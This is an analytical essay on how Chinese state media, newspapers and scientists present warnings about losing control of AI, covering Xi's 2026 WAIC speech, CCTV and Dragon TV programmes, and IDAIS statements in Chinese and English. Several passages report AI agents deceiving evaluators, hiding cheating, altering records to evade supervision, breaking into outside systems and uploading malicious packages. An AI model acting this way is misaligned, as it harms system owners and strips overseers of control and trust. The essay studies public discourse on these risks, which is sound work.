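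| CCTV News, video clip, 17 July | Chinese, phone and web users | Not in the accompanying text |
| CCTV, *Focus Report*, 18 July | Chinese, television viewers | Once, from the narrator |
| Xinhua, commentary, 19 July | Chinese, general readers | Twice, with no example |
| Foreign ministry, summary, 17 July | English, foreigners | Left out |

The CCTV clip, taken from the safety section of the speech, was headlined "Xi Jinping: Ensure that AI is always under human control". Other sites carried it widely, including a Hangzhou news portal, a newspaper site in Jiangsu and the army's news site. People who saw only the clip would not have learned that Xi had also spoken about losing control of AI.

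*Focus Report* (焦点访谈) is one of CCTV's best-known current affairs programmes. CGAIG's *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026) is an English transcript of an episode, and comes from a Fudan University centre whose secretary-general appeared on the programme. Xue Lan spoke five times in the episode. He praised Xi's historical and global perspective, and said China's aims differ from the race that many Europeans and Americans describe. His example of people's natural concerns about AI was that some languages and cultures might be underrepresented. He was not shown mentioning loss of control, although he told People's Daily that same month that it was the most worrying danger. CCTV's editors may have cut a remark about it.

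Xinhua's reporters came closest to explaining the danger. In their commentary, they repeated Xi's sentence and wrote that China acts to stop AI from getting out of control and harming human welfare. But their examples of what could go wrong were biased algorithms, information bubbles and misuse of personal data. They also assured readers that making AI trustworthy does not mean putting it in shackles. A reader could easily have concluded that "loss of control" meant these familiar problems.

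*President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account for foreigners, kept the line about human control but left out the one about losing it. Foreign journalists mostly led with other subjects too. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) began with global cooperation and Xi's complaint about national security, while KrASIA, a business site that covers Asia, began with his appeal to developing countries. Officials were therefore not saving the frightening material for foreigners, and readers of Chinese had, if anything, a better chance of seeing it.

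### Four versions of Bengio

Bengio took part by video on the opening day, and the accounts of what he said differ even more.

- **Science and Technology Daily.** Long and Wang, writing in Chinese, quoted him on the great power of machine intelligence, the danger of reckless decisions or of AI that serves only a few, and misuse as a threat to all countries.
- **Economic Information Daily.** This Chinese newspaper reported his fear that safeguards might not improve as fast as AI's abilities.
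- **CCTV.** The channel's reporter Xu Zhuoyang told viewers of a special edition of *News 1+1* that, according to Bengio, nobody yet knows how to train systems that are safe and controllable. A nuclear crisis has happened once in history, but a large-scale loss of control over AI must not happen even once.
- **A press release.** The Thai newspaper site Daily News' *2026 WAIC Opened with Focus on Global AI Co-development* (2026) carried an English text in which he "proposed three core principles": compulsory safety checks, standard risk management and a fair distribution of AI's benefits.

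Bengio also appeared at Concordia AI's forum, so he may have given more than one talk, and the editors may not be responsible for all of the differences. Even so, the press release is remarkably mild, given that Bengio spends much of his time warning about catastrophe.

CCTV's version is the most important for judging what the Chinese public hears, because the state broadcaster told a domestic audience, in Chinese, that humanity can't risk losing control of AI on a large scale even once. Xu then contrasted Bengio with Richard Sutton, another Turing laureate, who thinks today's AI only moves human knowledge around and can't yet learn for itself. According to the published text, Xu said their clash broadened people's view of how the industry could develop. The two men disagree less than that suggests, because Sutton is criticizing current systems, while Bengio mostly fears future ones. Xu closed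 with a pun on *ai* (爱), the Chinese word for love, saying that believing in love comes before believing in AI.

Only the specialist press reported the smaller details of the forum. The Ministry of Science and Technology officially sponsored it, and one discussion there was awkward for Xi's message, as he had just called on countries to encourage open source. Sören Mindermann, a researcher from Cambridge, said that developers should remove the most dangerous knowledge about pandemics from a model's training data, because it is hard to remove after training. He also wanted cloud companies to check users' identities before allowing access to high-risk abilities. That check would do little about a model small enough to run on a private computer. Jeff Wu, an independent researcher, strongly favoured openness but admitted that some knowledge becomes very dangerous when it spreads.

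### An evening for seventy people

Yao gave his clearest warning of the week to a much smaller audience, at a closed-door dialogue on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure. CnAISDA organised the event on the evening of 18 July at a convention centre on Shanghai's West Bund. The hosts included three Tsinghua institutes and the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies, a state think tank that works on how China communicates with the world.

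More than 70 people attended, according to the Institute for AI International Governance. They included Chinese experts from universities, think tanks and companies, delegates from Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from embassies. Yao opened the meeting with his list of three risks. Xue then spoke about how to assess a country's AI capability, Xu Wei of Tsinghua about safety benchmarks, and Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory about a "maturity model", a scale for grading how well an organisation manages safety. An open discussion followed and covered questions such as whether countries could accept each other's standards.

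A closed meeting suits this kind of work because an engineer may be more willing to admit that a test doesn't work when no journalist is present, and a diplomat can ask a basic question without embarrassment. But it can't warn the public. The institute published its English account four days later, so foreigners could read the list more easily than most people in Shanghai.

### Standing, trade and friends abroad

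Some observers think WAIC now gives official standing and a national audience to warnings about AI. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo, a technology analyst who attended in both 2025 and 2026, calls Xi's words on safety "groundbreaking". A leading safety researcher joked to attendees that those words "could have been written by me". Triolo also describes a growing network of Chinese institutions that test models and write standards. The chair's statement from the 2026 conference calls for "agile governance" (敏捷治理), so Xue's vocabulary has become official too.

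Others see the conference as a trade fair with a summit attached. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive who wrote the opening part of the same report, found that Chinese companies building the most advanced models generally treat safety as rules to follow rather than a research priority. He says regulators care mainly about information security and what chatbots say. He found that loss of control was largely absent from the companies' priorities, and he expects proposals based on it to get little support.

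Triolo and Graylin were probably listening to different people. Triolo writes mostly about the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua and Zeng's institute, which all work on safety. Graylin writes about commercial developers, though he agrees that some safety institutions are paying more attention to loss of control. His observation is more worrying because those companies train most of China's leading models. Several people told him that American limits on chip sales make matters worse, because laboratories short of computing power will skimp on tests. That may be true, but people who want more chips also have an interest in making this argument.

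The diplomatic purpose is clearest in the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Li Qiang proposed it at WAIC in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech. Its members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, but no major Western democracy. Graylin describes it as a project to give developing countries infrastructure and skills. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years and called the organisation a milestone. The Next Web's *Xi tells World AI Conference no single country should monopolise AI* treated the speech largely as an appeal to developing countries and a criticism of Washington.

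The specialists in DigiChina's collection largely agree about this aim. Kendra Schaefer, of the research firm Trivium China, thinks WAICO is a bid to compete with the United States over global rules and to get developing countries to build on Chinese AI. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, writes that Xi's lines about respecting other civilisations are not meant for policymakers in Washington. Lu adds that Chinese companies want to sell their models abroad, so their government has a reason to show that it takes foreign worries about safety seriously. She leaves open whether the new tone is strategic or opportunistic.

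Diplomacy also shifts the conference's focus away from catastrophic risks, because many governments have other priorities for AI. According to Graylin, most non-government groups that submitted comments before a UN meeting on AI in Geneva in early July ranked safety first, while governments prioritized capacity building. A host who wants 29 signatures is therefore likely to talk more about training places than about AI systems that resist being switched off.

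Since 17 July 2026, academicians who have to stay in line with party policy, and editors who publish interviews with them, can quote President Xi on loss of control. This gives their warnings standing even if Xi used the phrase mainly to reassure foreign customers. Calls for a pause are less protected, because Xi did not support one and his image of the horse implies that AI development should continue.

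The case that the conference brought these warnings to a national audience is weaker. CCTV made Xi's phrase and Bengio's warning available to an enormous number of people, but the reasons behind them were mostly given only in the forums and the closed meeting. *Focus Report* did not explain how people might lose control of an AI system.

Visitors to WAIC, however, saw a crowded technology exhibition. Visits topped 400,000, more than 1,100 companies exhibited, and touts reportedly resold tickets for over 1,000 yuan, according to Sixth Tone's *At World AI Forum, Four Signs China’s AI Industry Is Growing Up*. Robots filled an entire floor, including one that took six minutes to make a cup of tea. Xinhua (2026) reported that the exhibition covered more than 100,000 square metres for the first time, with over 4,400 exhibits. A Xinhua photo caption in a local party newspaper called the robots the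 highlight that caught everyone's eye.

Samm Sacks, a researcher on Chinese technology policy who wrote for DigiChina, noticed that the crowds and the leadership speeches were in separate buildings across the street from each other. Many visitors focused on the humanoid robots, while officials and academics in the other building chose their words carefully. In the basement of a nearby shopping mall, she saw an elderly woman smiling and raising her fists at a humanoid robot wearing boxing gloves.

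Safety came up in this building too. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Sixth Tone that he had heard more discussion of cybersecurity and critical infrastructure than in earlier years, and speakers paid more attention to agents than to offensive chatbot answers. Companies were selling these agents to offices and factories, and a customer deciding whether to let an agent read company files has a practical reason to ask what happens when it ignores an instruction.

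It is too early to know how much effect the new language will have. Schaefer expects more testing of models before release and stricter limits on what companies can publish. Concordia AI headlined a September 2026 briefing with the news that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control, which suggests that Xi's phrase was still in use after the exhibition closed. In May, Concordia AI had reported from its own tests of frontier models that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating.

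## How much room warnings get in Chinese media

After Xi's speech at WAIC, editors in China could print the words "loss of control" (失控) without worrying that the phrase itself was off limits. It is still unclear how often and how prominently they print warnings of catastrophe. One can reasonably argue that such warnings are marginal, that they are tolerated, or that the state promotes them.

The case for calling these warnings marginal rests on how little space they get. Only 16 of WAIC's many forums in 2025 dealt with safety and governance, and Zhang Yaqin spent about 7% of a long public lecture on risk. The party newspaper Beijing Daily illustrated *人类如何驾驭人工智能？* (2026), its September article on how people can steer AI, with an image of a humanoid robot helping a pastry chef make mooncakes.

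Chinese newspapers discussed human extinction from AI long before Xi mentioned loss of control, which supports the view that such warnings are tolerated. In the summer of 2023, the Global Times ran a long feature in Chinese, *驯服AI,用技术对抗技术风险* ("Taming AI"). In it, Chen Zishuai and Yi Wen reported that Stephen Hawking and quite a few other scientists thought AI might wipe out humanity. They asked whether people should pause AI development, though they opened with Bill Gates's view that the risks are real but controllable.

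The evidence that Chinese media promote these warnings is more recent. Between August and October 2026, a Shanghai satellite channel, CCTV and a Xinhua newspaper all gave experts space to explain how AI might escape human control.

"Tolerated" best describes the status of AI warnings in Chinese media before mid-2026. Since then, state media seem to have promoted one kind of warning, in which AI agents misbehave at American companies and governments respond with better rules. Warnings that would require China to stop doing something are still marginal.

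### Television in 2026

In February Kai-Fu Lee (李开复), an investor who runs the AI company 01.AI, appeared in a Spring Festival programme on Yangshipin, the state broadcaster's video platform. He talked with the well-known host and scholar Jiang Changjian. In *Jiang Changjian in Conversation with Kai-Fu Lee*, Lee (2026) lists safety as one of four themes, along with AI agents for companies, productivity and education. He mentions Hinton's fear of runaway AI, but "instead of lingering in fear" he proposes "safety engineering", by which he means making AI explainable and keeping it in sandboxes.

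The Fudan Development Institute's English summary, *Changjian JIANG in Conversation with Kaifu LEE* (2026), has eight sentences. One is about safety, and the last advises young people not to fear AI. Lee also predicted that AI would be able to do 90% of human tasks within two to three years. If he is right, control is a more urgent subject than its one sentence suggests. But Lee is a businessman and was speaking at a holiday gala, so a long discussion of catastrophe would have been surprising.

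CCTV's programmes around WAIC in July were no more alarming. For one series, reporters asked young researchers about AI's "bottom line" and China's role in governance. CGAIG's *When AI Meets Youth* (2026) includes only the answers from the centre's own staff, in English. One researcher said that technology must not replace human beings. Another complained that coding agents sometimes run unexpected commands, and asked how much authority people should give them. None of the staff mentioned catastrophe, though other guests may have been more pessimistic.

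Xue Lan's appearance on *Focus Report* on 18 July is more telling, because he does worry about loss of control. His five remarks come to about 285 words in CGAIG's English transcript, or roughly two minutes of speech, and fewer than 30 of those words are about people's concerns of any kind. Lee is much more relaxed about AI, yet he was more direct about runaway AI in February than Xue was on CCTV in July. The most likely reason is that the episode was about the president's speech, and the experts were there to explain its merits.

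A month later Xue had a whole programme, the 19 August episode of *Liang Shuo* (两说), a talk show on Dragon TV, Shanghai's satellite channel. Yang Yudong, editor-in-chief of Yicai, hosted the episode, which aired at 10.30 p.m. Yicai's preview in Chinese, *AI狂飙，如何踩住"刹车"？* (2026) ("AI is racing ahead: how do we hit the brakes?"), opens by asking what people should do if AI evolves by itself until they can neither understand it nor intervene. The writer adds that this is a real possibility, not a science-fiction plot.

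The first of the episode's three parts covered this danger. Xue said people know exactly what nuclear weapons do, whereas AI contains huge unknowns. He added that self-improving AI could become uncontrollable once it passed a critical point. Yang asked him how to build a brake. Xue suggested red lines in technical standards, similar to the international rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. He had been less specific when his People's Daily interviewer asked whether a pause could work.

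In the rest of the episode, the two men discussed disputes between countries over AI governance, a deepfake fraud that cost a Hong Kong company HK$200 million, the future of schools, and what people can still do that machines can't. Xue said he believed in the rationality of human society, citing the founding of the United Nations after the Second World War. The example is not very reassuring, because countries acted only after tens of millions of people had died.

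### Four minutes of Zeng Yi on CCTV

The longest warning that any of the four gave on national television was Zeng's, on CCTV's *News Weekly* (新闻周刊) in late September. China Youth Net carries the Chinese text as *面对AI"越界" 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026) ("How can countries work together to hold the line as AI oversteps?"), and The Paper reposted it. The producers used eight remarks by Zeng, which total about 1,100 Chinese characters and take roughly four minutes to say aloud. Three are about the danger itself, four are about supervision, and the last is about talks between China and the United States.

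The programme began with the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Viewers heard that the agents had deceived their evaluators and tried to hide their cheating, and that nobody had told them to do this. Zeng explained that people sometimes solve problems by immoral means, that the internet is full of examples, and that AI has learned from them. He said the agent had no wish to hurt anyone but its methods were unacceptable, and he called this the real risk of AI. He added that an agent might break into a viewer's computer or phone if the answer to a problem was stored there.

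This is a much better explanation than *Focus Report* gave. A viewer could learn from it how a system without malice or consciousness gets out of control, and why that might matter at home. The producers also included Bengio's warning to the UN Security Council that humanity is driving fast while seeing less and less of the road. They reported that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had listed out-of-control AI beside the climate crisis as an "existential threat" (生存性威胁).

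The rest of the programme was less unsettling for the government. Both incidents that it described in detail involved OpenAI. In the second, an agent made an unauthorised visit in June to an Australian government website with health insurance statistics, and the company did not notify Australia until 10 September. Zeng said there were flaws in companies' self-discipline and in the regulations of the countries where the incidents happened, which in practice meant the United States. The reporters then turned to China's new AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which calls for human approval of important decisions and a separate identity for each agent.

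The programme promoted Chinese regulation but also aired doubts about whether it was enough. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, told viewers that no framework can guarantee that nothing will go wrong. The narrator called the new one only the first step of a long march. Xiao Qian (肖茜), the deputy head of Xue's institute, said that safety receives less than 10% of total investment in AI, and she included China in that criticism. Zeng wanted neutral bodies between government and companies to look for dangers that companies had missed, which would mean more supervision in China too.

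### Party newspapers

People's Daily has given Zeng and Xue more room than any broadcaster. In January 2026 it published Zeng's case for slowing down, and in July it ran an interview with Xue on loss of control. Other coverage in the paper suggests that these were exceptions. In the week after WAIC, its Overseas Edition, which is in Chinese but mainly for readers abroad, ran a series on the four questions about AI in Xi's speech.

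On 22 July 人民日报 (2026) printed Zhu Konglin's answer to the question of how to live with machines that think. He said AI is neither good nor evil in itself, that risk comes from how people and AI interact, and that AI must serve people and never rule them. The next day Xiao Qian told the paper that a biased or attacked algorithm could quickly affect finance, hospitals, transport and energy. She wanted people to keep the final say, but did not think governance should simply restrict the use of AI.

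On 24 July the reporter Wang Meihua worried about students who let AI think for them, comparing this to eating bread that somebody else has chewed. All these concerns are sensible, and what Xiao fears could lead to a disaster. But Zhu attributes the risk to how people use AI, and what Wang fears would happen even if every AI system did exactly what it was told.

On 28 October, Xinhua Daily Telegraph, a newspaper of the state news agency, published an article much closer to the scientists' fears. In *AI越界警示* (2026) ("A warning from AI that oversteps"), Hu Naying (呼娜英), who works on safety governance at the state research institute CAICT, described models that had invented identities and altered records to avoid supervision. One had tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Some had inferred that their target was probably a real system, but then reasoned that it was part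 of the test and carried on.

Her institute had tried to reproduce such behaviour, and under certain test conditions some frontier models exceeded their authority and attacked real systems. This result is valuable because Chinese readers had mostly heard about such cases from American companies. She wrote that the incidents do not prove that AI is generally out of control or has a will of its own, and that some testers had switched off the safeguards that ordinary users would meet. But she warned that telling a model not to go online is no substitute for disconnecting it.

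Hu Naying did not identify the models her institute tested, so readers could not tell whether any were Chinese. She admitted, however, that China's methods for testing models during development and monitoring them after release still need work. This is about as critical of Chinese practice as the party press gets on this subject, and it came from an official institute that would probably do some of the extra testing.

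### Sixty-one articles about Western warnings

The best count of what commercial media publish covers foreign writers. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) examines mainland coverage of four Western essays that all predict superintelligence within a few years. Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, did the work as a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and the online magazine AI Frontiers published it in May.

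| Essay | Main argument | Chinese sources |
|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* (Leopold Aschenbrenner) | The United States should keep its lead through a huge state project | 13 |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks and others) | Countries may deter each other from building superintelligence | 6 |
| *AI 2027* (Daniel Kokotajlo and others) | A forecast of a race between the United States and China | More than 20 |
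| *The Adolescence of Technology* (Dario Amodei) | The main dangers of powerful AI and how to defend against them | More than 20 |

Duff classed 85% of the 61 sources he analysed as neutral, meaning they took no position on the essay. Most had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and six had more. The busiest discussions were on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where threads on Amodei's essay had nearly 280,000 views. One user there compared humanity to passengers still discussing dinner while the front of their car has gone over a cliff. Duff estimates that coverage of *AI 2027* and of Amodei's essay probably reached over a million readers each.

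Only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is central to all four essays. It came up in 60% of the sources on *AI 2027* but 18% of those on Amodei's essay, in which he calls the Chinese Communist Party a threat. A headhunting firm translated "CCP" as "large state entities". Wallstreetcn, the financial news provider, published an almost complete translation but left out the paragraph that singled out the party. It kept Amodei's general discussion of how authoritarian governments might misuse AI.

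Duff thinks individual writers and editors probably made these cuts, because the original essays seem to be freely accessible in China and some sources did discuss the passages about China. He also thinks readers may be more interested in technology than in geopolitics. That could explain why a summary skips the subject, but self-censorship is a much better explanation for why a translator would keep nearly everything and drop one paragraph about the party.

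The study therefore shows that Chinese editors will publish a frightening forecast about AI, and that they are more cautious about harming the party's reputation than about predictions of human extinction. It is weaker evidence that they approve of the forecast. Duff describes the coverage as sympathetic, but an editor may have published a neutral summary only to attract clicks. Duff's collection would also lack posts that censors had already deleted, which would make the media look freer than they are.

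The four essays can't show how much freedom Chinese scientists have, because they were all written by people who work in the West. An editor takes little risk by translating an American's fears about American laboratories, but a professor in Beijing would risk more by saying the same about a laboratory nearby. Duff's suggestion that China had "no coherent, state-led narrative" about very advanced AI is also out of date, since Xi's speech and the programmes that followed came after he published.

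Chinese media's appetite for foreign warnings predates these essays. In *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024), an anonymous writer on Chinese AI policy observed that several Chinese outlets quickly translate any interview with Sam Altman, Yoshua Bengio or Stuart Russell. Coverage of foreign figures may even displace coverage of Chinese ones. When Xue and Zeng joined a panel on existential risk hosted by US senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, the widely syndicated Chinese commentary that Duff found stressed what Sanders had said.

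### The technology and business press

By the autumn of 2026, Chinese technology media had plenty of material on AI's dangers, nearly all of it American. On 15 September the portal China.com carried a TMTPost article whose title is a question about how far humanity is from losing control of AI. It began with Amodei's call for the whole industry to brake. The writer said AI destroying humanity had been a subject for Hollywood until recent events suddenly made it real. One example was a group of OpenAI agents that in May uploaded more than 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a software library.

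Two minutes earlier, the same portal had posted a much more cynical article by a blogger called 柒月临逆者, who thought it naive to expect the American companies to slow down and compared them to people who find their nuclear button getting hot and discuss buying a lock for the safe. The blogger doubted the executives' motives but not the danger, and wrote that slowing down had become a matter of survival.

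Chinese executives can get prominent space to reassure readers about AI. On 25 October National Business Daily, a financial newspaper, published an interview by Li Shaoting (2026) with Liu Qingfeng (刘庆峰), the chairman of the AI company iFlytek. The advice in the headline was not to worry about loss of control for now. Liu said that fears of a complete loss of control have no basis in reality yet, though he would not rule it out in future. He argued that AI that appears to rewrite its own code is only following people's instructions, inside an environment whose limits people have set.

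OpenAI's agents had left such an environment three months earlier. Liu is more persuasive about jobs, which he considers more urgent. He expects that 10–20% of people could produce everything society needs within five to ten years, and he suggests a three-day week, four-hour days and even wages for daily exercise. His interview shows how newspapers may neglect catastrophic risks because another frightening subject seems more immediate.

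### Short videos and lecture halls

Loss of control has also become a subject for short videos, which have a much larger audience than Hu Naying's writing. In October Hebei's provincial broadcaster promoted *比AI乱说话更可怕的风险* ("A risk more frightening than AI talking nonsense", 2026), an item about robots that injure people. In November Qilu Evening News (2026), a newspaper in Shandong, asked in a video title how far people are from losing control of AI. Its expert, Yu Zhuo, who heads the metaverse school at a local vocational university, said that people have in effect already handed smart roads and smart cities over to AI, so losing control could do damage in the physical world.

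The titles are as alarming as anything by Zeng, but the arguments are less developed, and viewers hear from whichever expert the station could find. A short video from CCTV's website, which Yangcheng Evening News (2026) reposted on 27 September, was more careful. An unnamed expert said the model had planned its own route to a goal researchers had given it, which does not mean it had become conscious. This is correct and useful, but it could mislead viewers who assume that only a conscious machine is dangerous.

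University lectures give speakers the most time, but speakers have not used them to give the most frightening warnings. Xue's published lecture at Tsinghua in July 2026 did not discuss catastrophe, and Jiang Xiaoyuan gave the bluntest public talk, in 2017, in a newspaper's lecture series. University websites do carry joint warnings by Chinese and foreign scientists. In May, Zhang Yaqin's institute at Tsinghua published in Chinese the IDAIS statement from London, which warned that attackers with little technical skill might be able to use some state-level cyberattack methods within a year. Few people outside the field are likely to look for it on an institute's news page.

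### What people say freely and what they rarely say

| Claim | Example in Chinese | How common it is |
|---|---|---|
| AI could cause human extinction | Zeng in a Guancha headline, July 2026 | Fairly common, often with a foreign source |
| People could lose control of AI | Zeng on *News Weekly*, September 2026 | Common since July 2026 |
| American companies have been careless | TMTPost on RubyGems, September 2026 | Common |
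| AI companies in general neglect safety | Zeng in Wenhui Bao, May 2023 | Occasional, without Chinese names |
| China's own testing has gaps | Hu Naying, October 2026 | Rare and mild |
| Developers should pause | Zeng in Wenhui Bao, May 2023 | Rare from Chinese scientists |
| A named Chinese laboratory or the party's AI policy is reckless | No clear example | Very rare, if it appears at all |

The 2023 interview is the best evidence that someone can demand a halt within China. Zeng told Shen that companies were all rushing into large models but few people said how to prevent the risks, and that a six-month pause was necessary. A Shanghai newspaper printed this in Chinese for ordinary readers. However, Zeng named no company, and the pause would mainly have held back American ones.

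The empty last row does not prove that the authorities forbid such criticism. The CAS code of conduct would make such criticism difficult for Yao, but it does not cover the other three. Scientists may believe that the leading American laboratories should slow down first. They may also have no Chinese case to criticise. Most of the American incidents became public because companies disclosed them or outsiders found them, and independent researchers exposed the RubyGems attack only after four months. A Chinese laboratory could have had a similar accident without anyone outside it knowing.

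Better evidence of a ban would be an instruction to editors, a deleted article, or a speech whose criticism was cut before publication. Duff's comparison of Amodei's essay with the Wallstreetcn translation is evidence of the last kind, but the translation omitted an attack on the party, not a warning about AI. The clearest comparison involving a Chinese scientist's call to slow down is evidence against a ban. When editors at China Daily shortened Zeng's People's Daily interview for foreign readers, they kept his advice to slow down and put it in the headline.

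## What the same people say at home and abroad

Frightening claims about AI appear in Chinese newspapers and on television. The three closest comparisons of what scientists say at home and abroad suggest that they don't play down the danger at home. Xue, Zeng and the signers of the 2026 IDAIS statement described it at least as strongly in Chinese as in English. Their Chinese and English messages differ more in what they want done about AI and in what they say about China.

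### The international record

On 18 July 2023 Zeng briefed the UN Security Council at its first meeting on AI. Speaking in English, he said AI carries a risk of human extinction because nobody has found a way to stop it from exploiting human weaknesses. He gave the same reason at the World Peace Forum in Beijing three years later. In remarks transcribed in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, he recalled also telling the Council that AI should not make decisions about nuclear weapons.

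Most of the record comes from IDAIS. Its *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signers of its first four statements. *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), an English report from Tsinghua IIIS, which Yao heads, lists the best-known signers of the fifth.

| Meeting | Which of the four signed | Main demands |
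|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Yao, Zeng, Zhang Yaqin | Registration of powerful models, and immediate shutdown of any that cross a red line |
| Beijing, March 2024 | All four | Five red lines, and access to world markets only for countries that enforce them |
| Venice, September 2024 | Yao, Zeng, Xue | Plans for AI emergencies, proof of safety before release, and ways for countries to check each other's claims |
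| Shanghai, July 2025 | Yao, Xue, Zhang Yaqin | Compulsory safety tests, red lines that others can verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start |
| London, April 2026 | At least Yao and Zhang Yaqin | Tests for hacking and biological abilities, delayed release of dangerous models, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA |

The signers of the first statement thought AI might pose an existential risk to humanity within decades. They wanted governments to monitor large data centres and register every model above a certain level of ability, including open-source copies. The four founders stressed different things when they announced it, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley. Bengio and Russell said that developers who can't show their systems are safe should not build them.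 Zhang Yaqin called for heavy investment in safety research, and Yao called for global cooperation. But Yao and Zhang had also signed a text that would require developers of the most advanced models to satisfy regulators both during training and before release, so a scientist may sign a stricter demand than he would choose to make himself.

The Beijing meeting produced the five red lines that Zhou Bowen's team later used in its own paper. The fifth line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is that no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four. The signers put the burden of proof on developers, who could meet it with tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

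BAAI, the laboratory that Huang Tiejun chairs, helped to host the meeting, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), an announcement by the American non-profit FAR.AI. Huang signed the statement, as did Zhang Peng, who runs the Chinese model developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. So at least some people who build China's models were willing to accept the burden of proof in public. On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who, according to the organisers, "expressed enthusiasm".

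In Venice the signers asked for a "safety case", a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that a system's design is safe. They wrote that governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before a developer trained the most capable models further. Zhang Yaqin attended, but IDAIS does not list him among the signers. He said at the time that many governments, "including China", had used the group's statements when writing their policies, according to another FAR.AI announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. He co-founded the group, so he has a reason to think well of its influence.

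The Shanghai Consensus of July 2025, which is about deception, says that some of today's AI systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Its signers included Fu Ying (傅莹), a former vice foreign minister who had also signed statements in Beijing and Venice, and Hu Naying of CAICT. Hu made the same point to Chinese readers in October 2026, when she described her institute's tests in Xinhua Daily Telegraph.

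Party media reported the Shanghai Consensus in Chinese within days. On 29 July 2025 Huanqiu, the website of the Global Times, wrote that AI smarter than people might escape human control or fall into criminal hands, with catastrophic results. The reporter, Gu Yu, added that there was already evidence of systems deceiving their developers. Gu compared the earlier Beijing red lines to the 紧箍咒, the spell in the novel *Journey to the West* that tightens a band around the Monkey King's head when he misbehaves. The comparison suits Chinese readers because the Monkey King is much stronger than the monk who controls him. The short article gave more space to the danger than to the remedies.

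In London the following April, the signers focused on people who might use AI for attacks. They wrote that AI systems were outperforming experts with doctorates on tasks relevant to designing pathogens, and that users routinely got around the safeguards on current models. They mentioned loss of control only at the end, as a later danger, and wrote that the present trouble with hacking should serve as a warning of it. Alarm about superintelligence therefore doesn't rise steadily across the five statements.

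The most drastic demand came from outside IDAIS. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the American non-profit behind the 2023 letter, published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" (*What open letters have been written about AI safety?* gives the text). The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. That could take decades, whereas the 2023 letter had asked for a six-month pause. The institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, lists dangers ranging from human extinction to the loss of civil liberties. Zeng later said in Washington that he, Xue and Max Tegmark were among the people behind the statement.

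He said so at a panel on AI's existential risks that Senator Bernie Sanders held on Capitol Hill, where Tegmark and the AI researcher David Krueger also spoke. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) dates the panel to the evening of Wednesday 29 April 2026, and Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) announced it that afternoon. Xue and Zeng joined by video, and Sanders thanked them for being up at seven in the morning. It was already Thursday 30 April in Beijing, which is the date Tsinghua gives.

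American critics attacked Sanders for inviting Xue and Zeng. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. So Xue and Zeng's audience included people who distrusted them because they were Chinese.

### One statement in two languages

A joint statement allows the cleanest comparison because the signers, date and argument are the same in both languages. Zhang Yaqin's institute, Tsinghua AIR, has posted three of the IDAIS statements on its website in Chinese with the English below: the 2023 text, the Venice text in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), and the London text, posted on 27 May 2026.

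The Chinese version of the London statement leaves out none of the demands. In both languages, the signers want tests before release and delays if the results are bad. They want a legal agreement to enforce this because they don't think voluntary promises are enough. Both versions say that the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate. In the Chinese version, the last demand is missing its bullet point and runs on from the one before.

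Some of the details did change in translation, in London and in the earlier statements.

| Statement | English | Chinese | The Chinese is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI "may" pose an existential risk | AI "will" (将) pose one | Stronger |
| Venice | Many experts expect AI as clever as people "imminently" | Many expect it "sooner" than the coming decades | Weaker |
| London | Some damage from cyberattacks is now "likely" | It is "hard to avoid" (难以避免) | Stronger |
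| London | Significant damage is "likely" in the coming year | It "may" (可能) happen | Weaker |
| London | "Trillions of dollars" are at stake | Hundreds of billions of dollars (数千亿美元) | Weaker |
| London | "Millions of lives" are at stake | Tens of millions of lives (数千万条生命) | Stronger |

In the two figures at the bottom, the translation divides the money by ten and multiplies the deaths by ten, probably by mistake. A censor who wanted to calm readers would be unlikely to increase the number of deaths. English has a new word for every three zeros (thousand, million, billion), but Chinese has one for every four: 万 is ten thousand and 亿 is a hundred million. "Trillions" should be 数万亿 and "millions" should be 数百万, but the translator wrote 千 (thousand) instead of 万 in the first and instead of 百 in the second.

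The other changes also go in both directions. The change from "likely" to "may" is especially weak evidence, because 可能 can mean anything from "possible" to "probable" and translators often use it for both. The 2023 change is harder to excuse, because 将 plainly means "will". That change made the Chinese version of the group's central claim more frightening than the English one.

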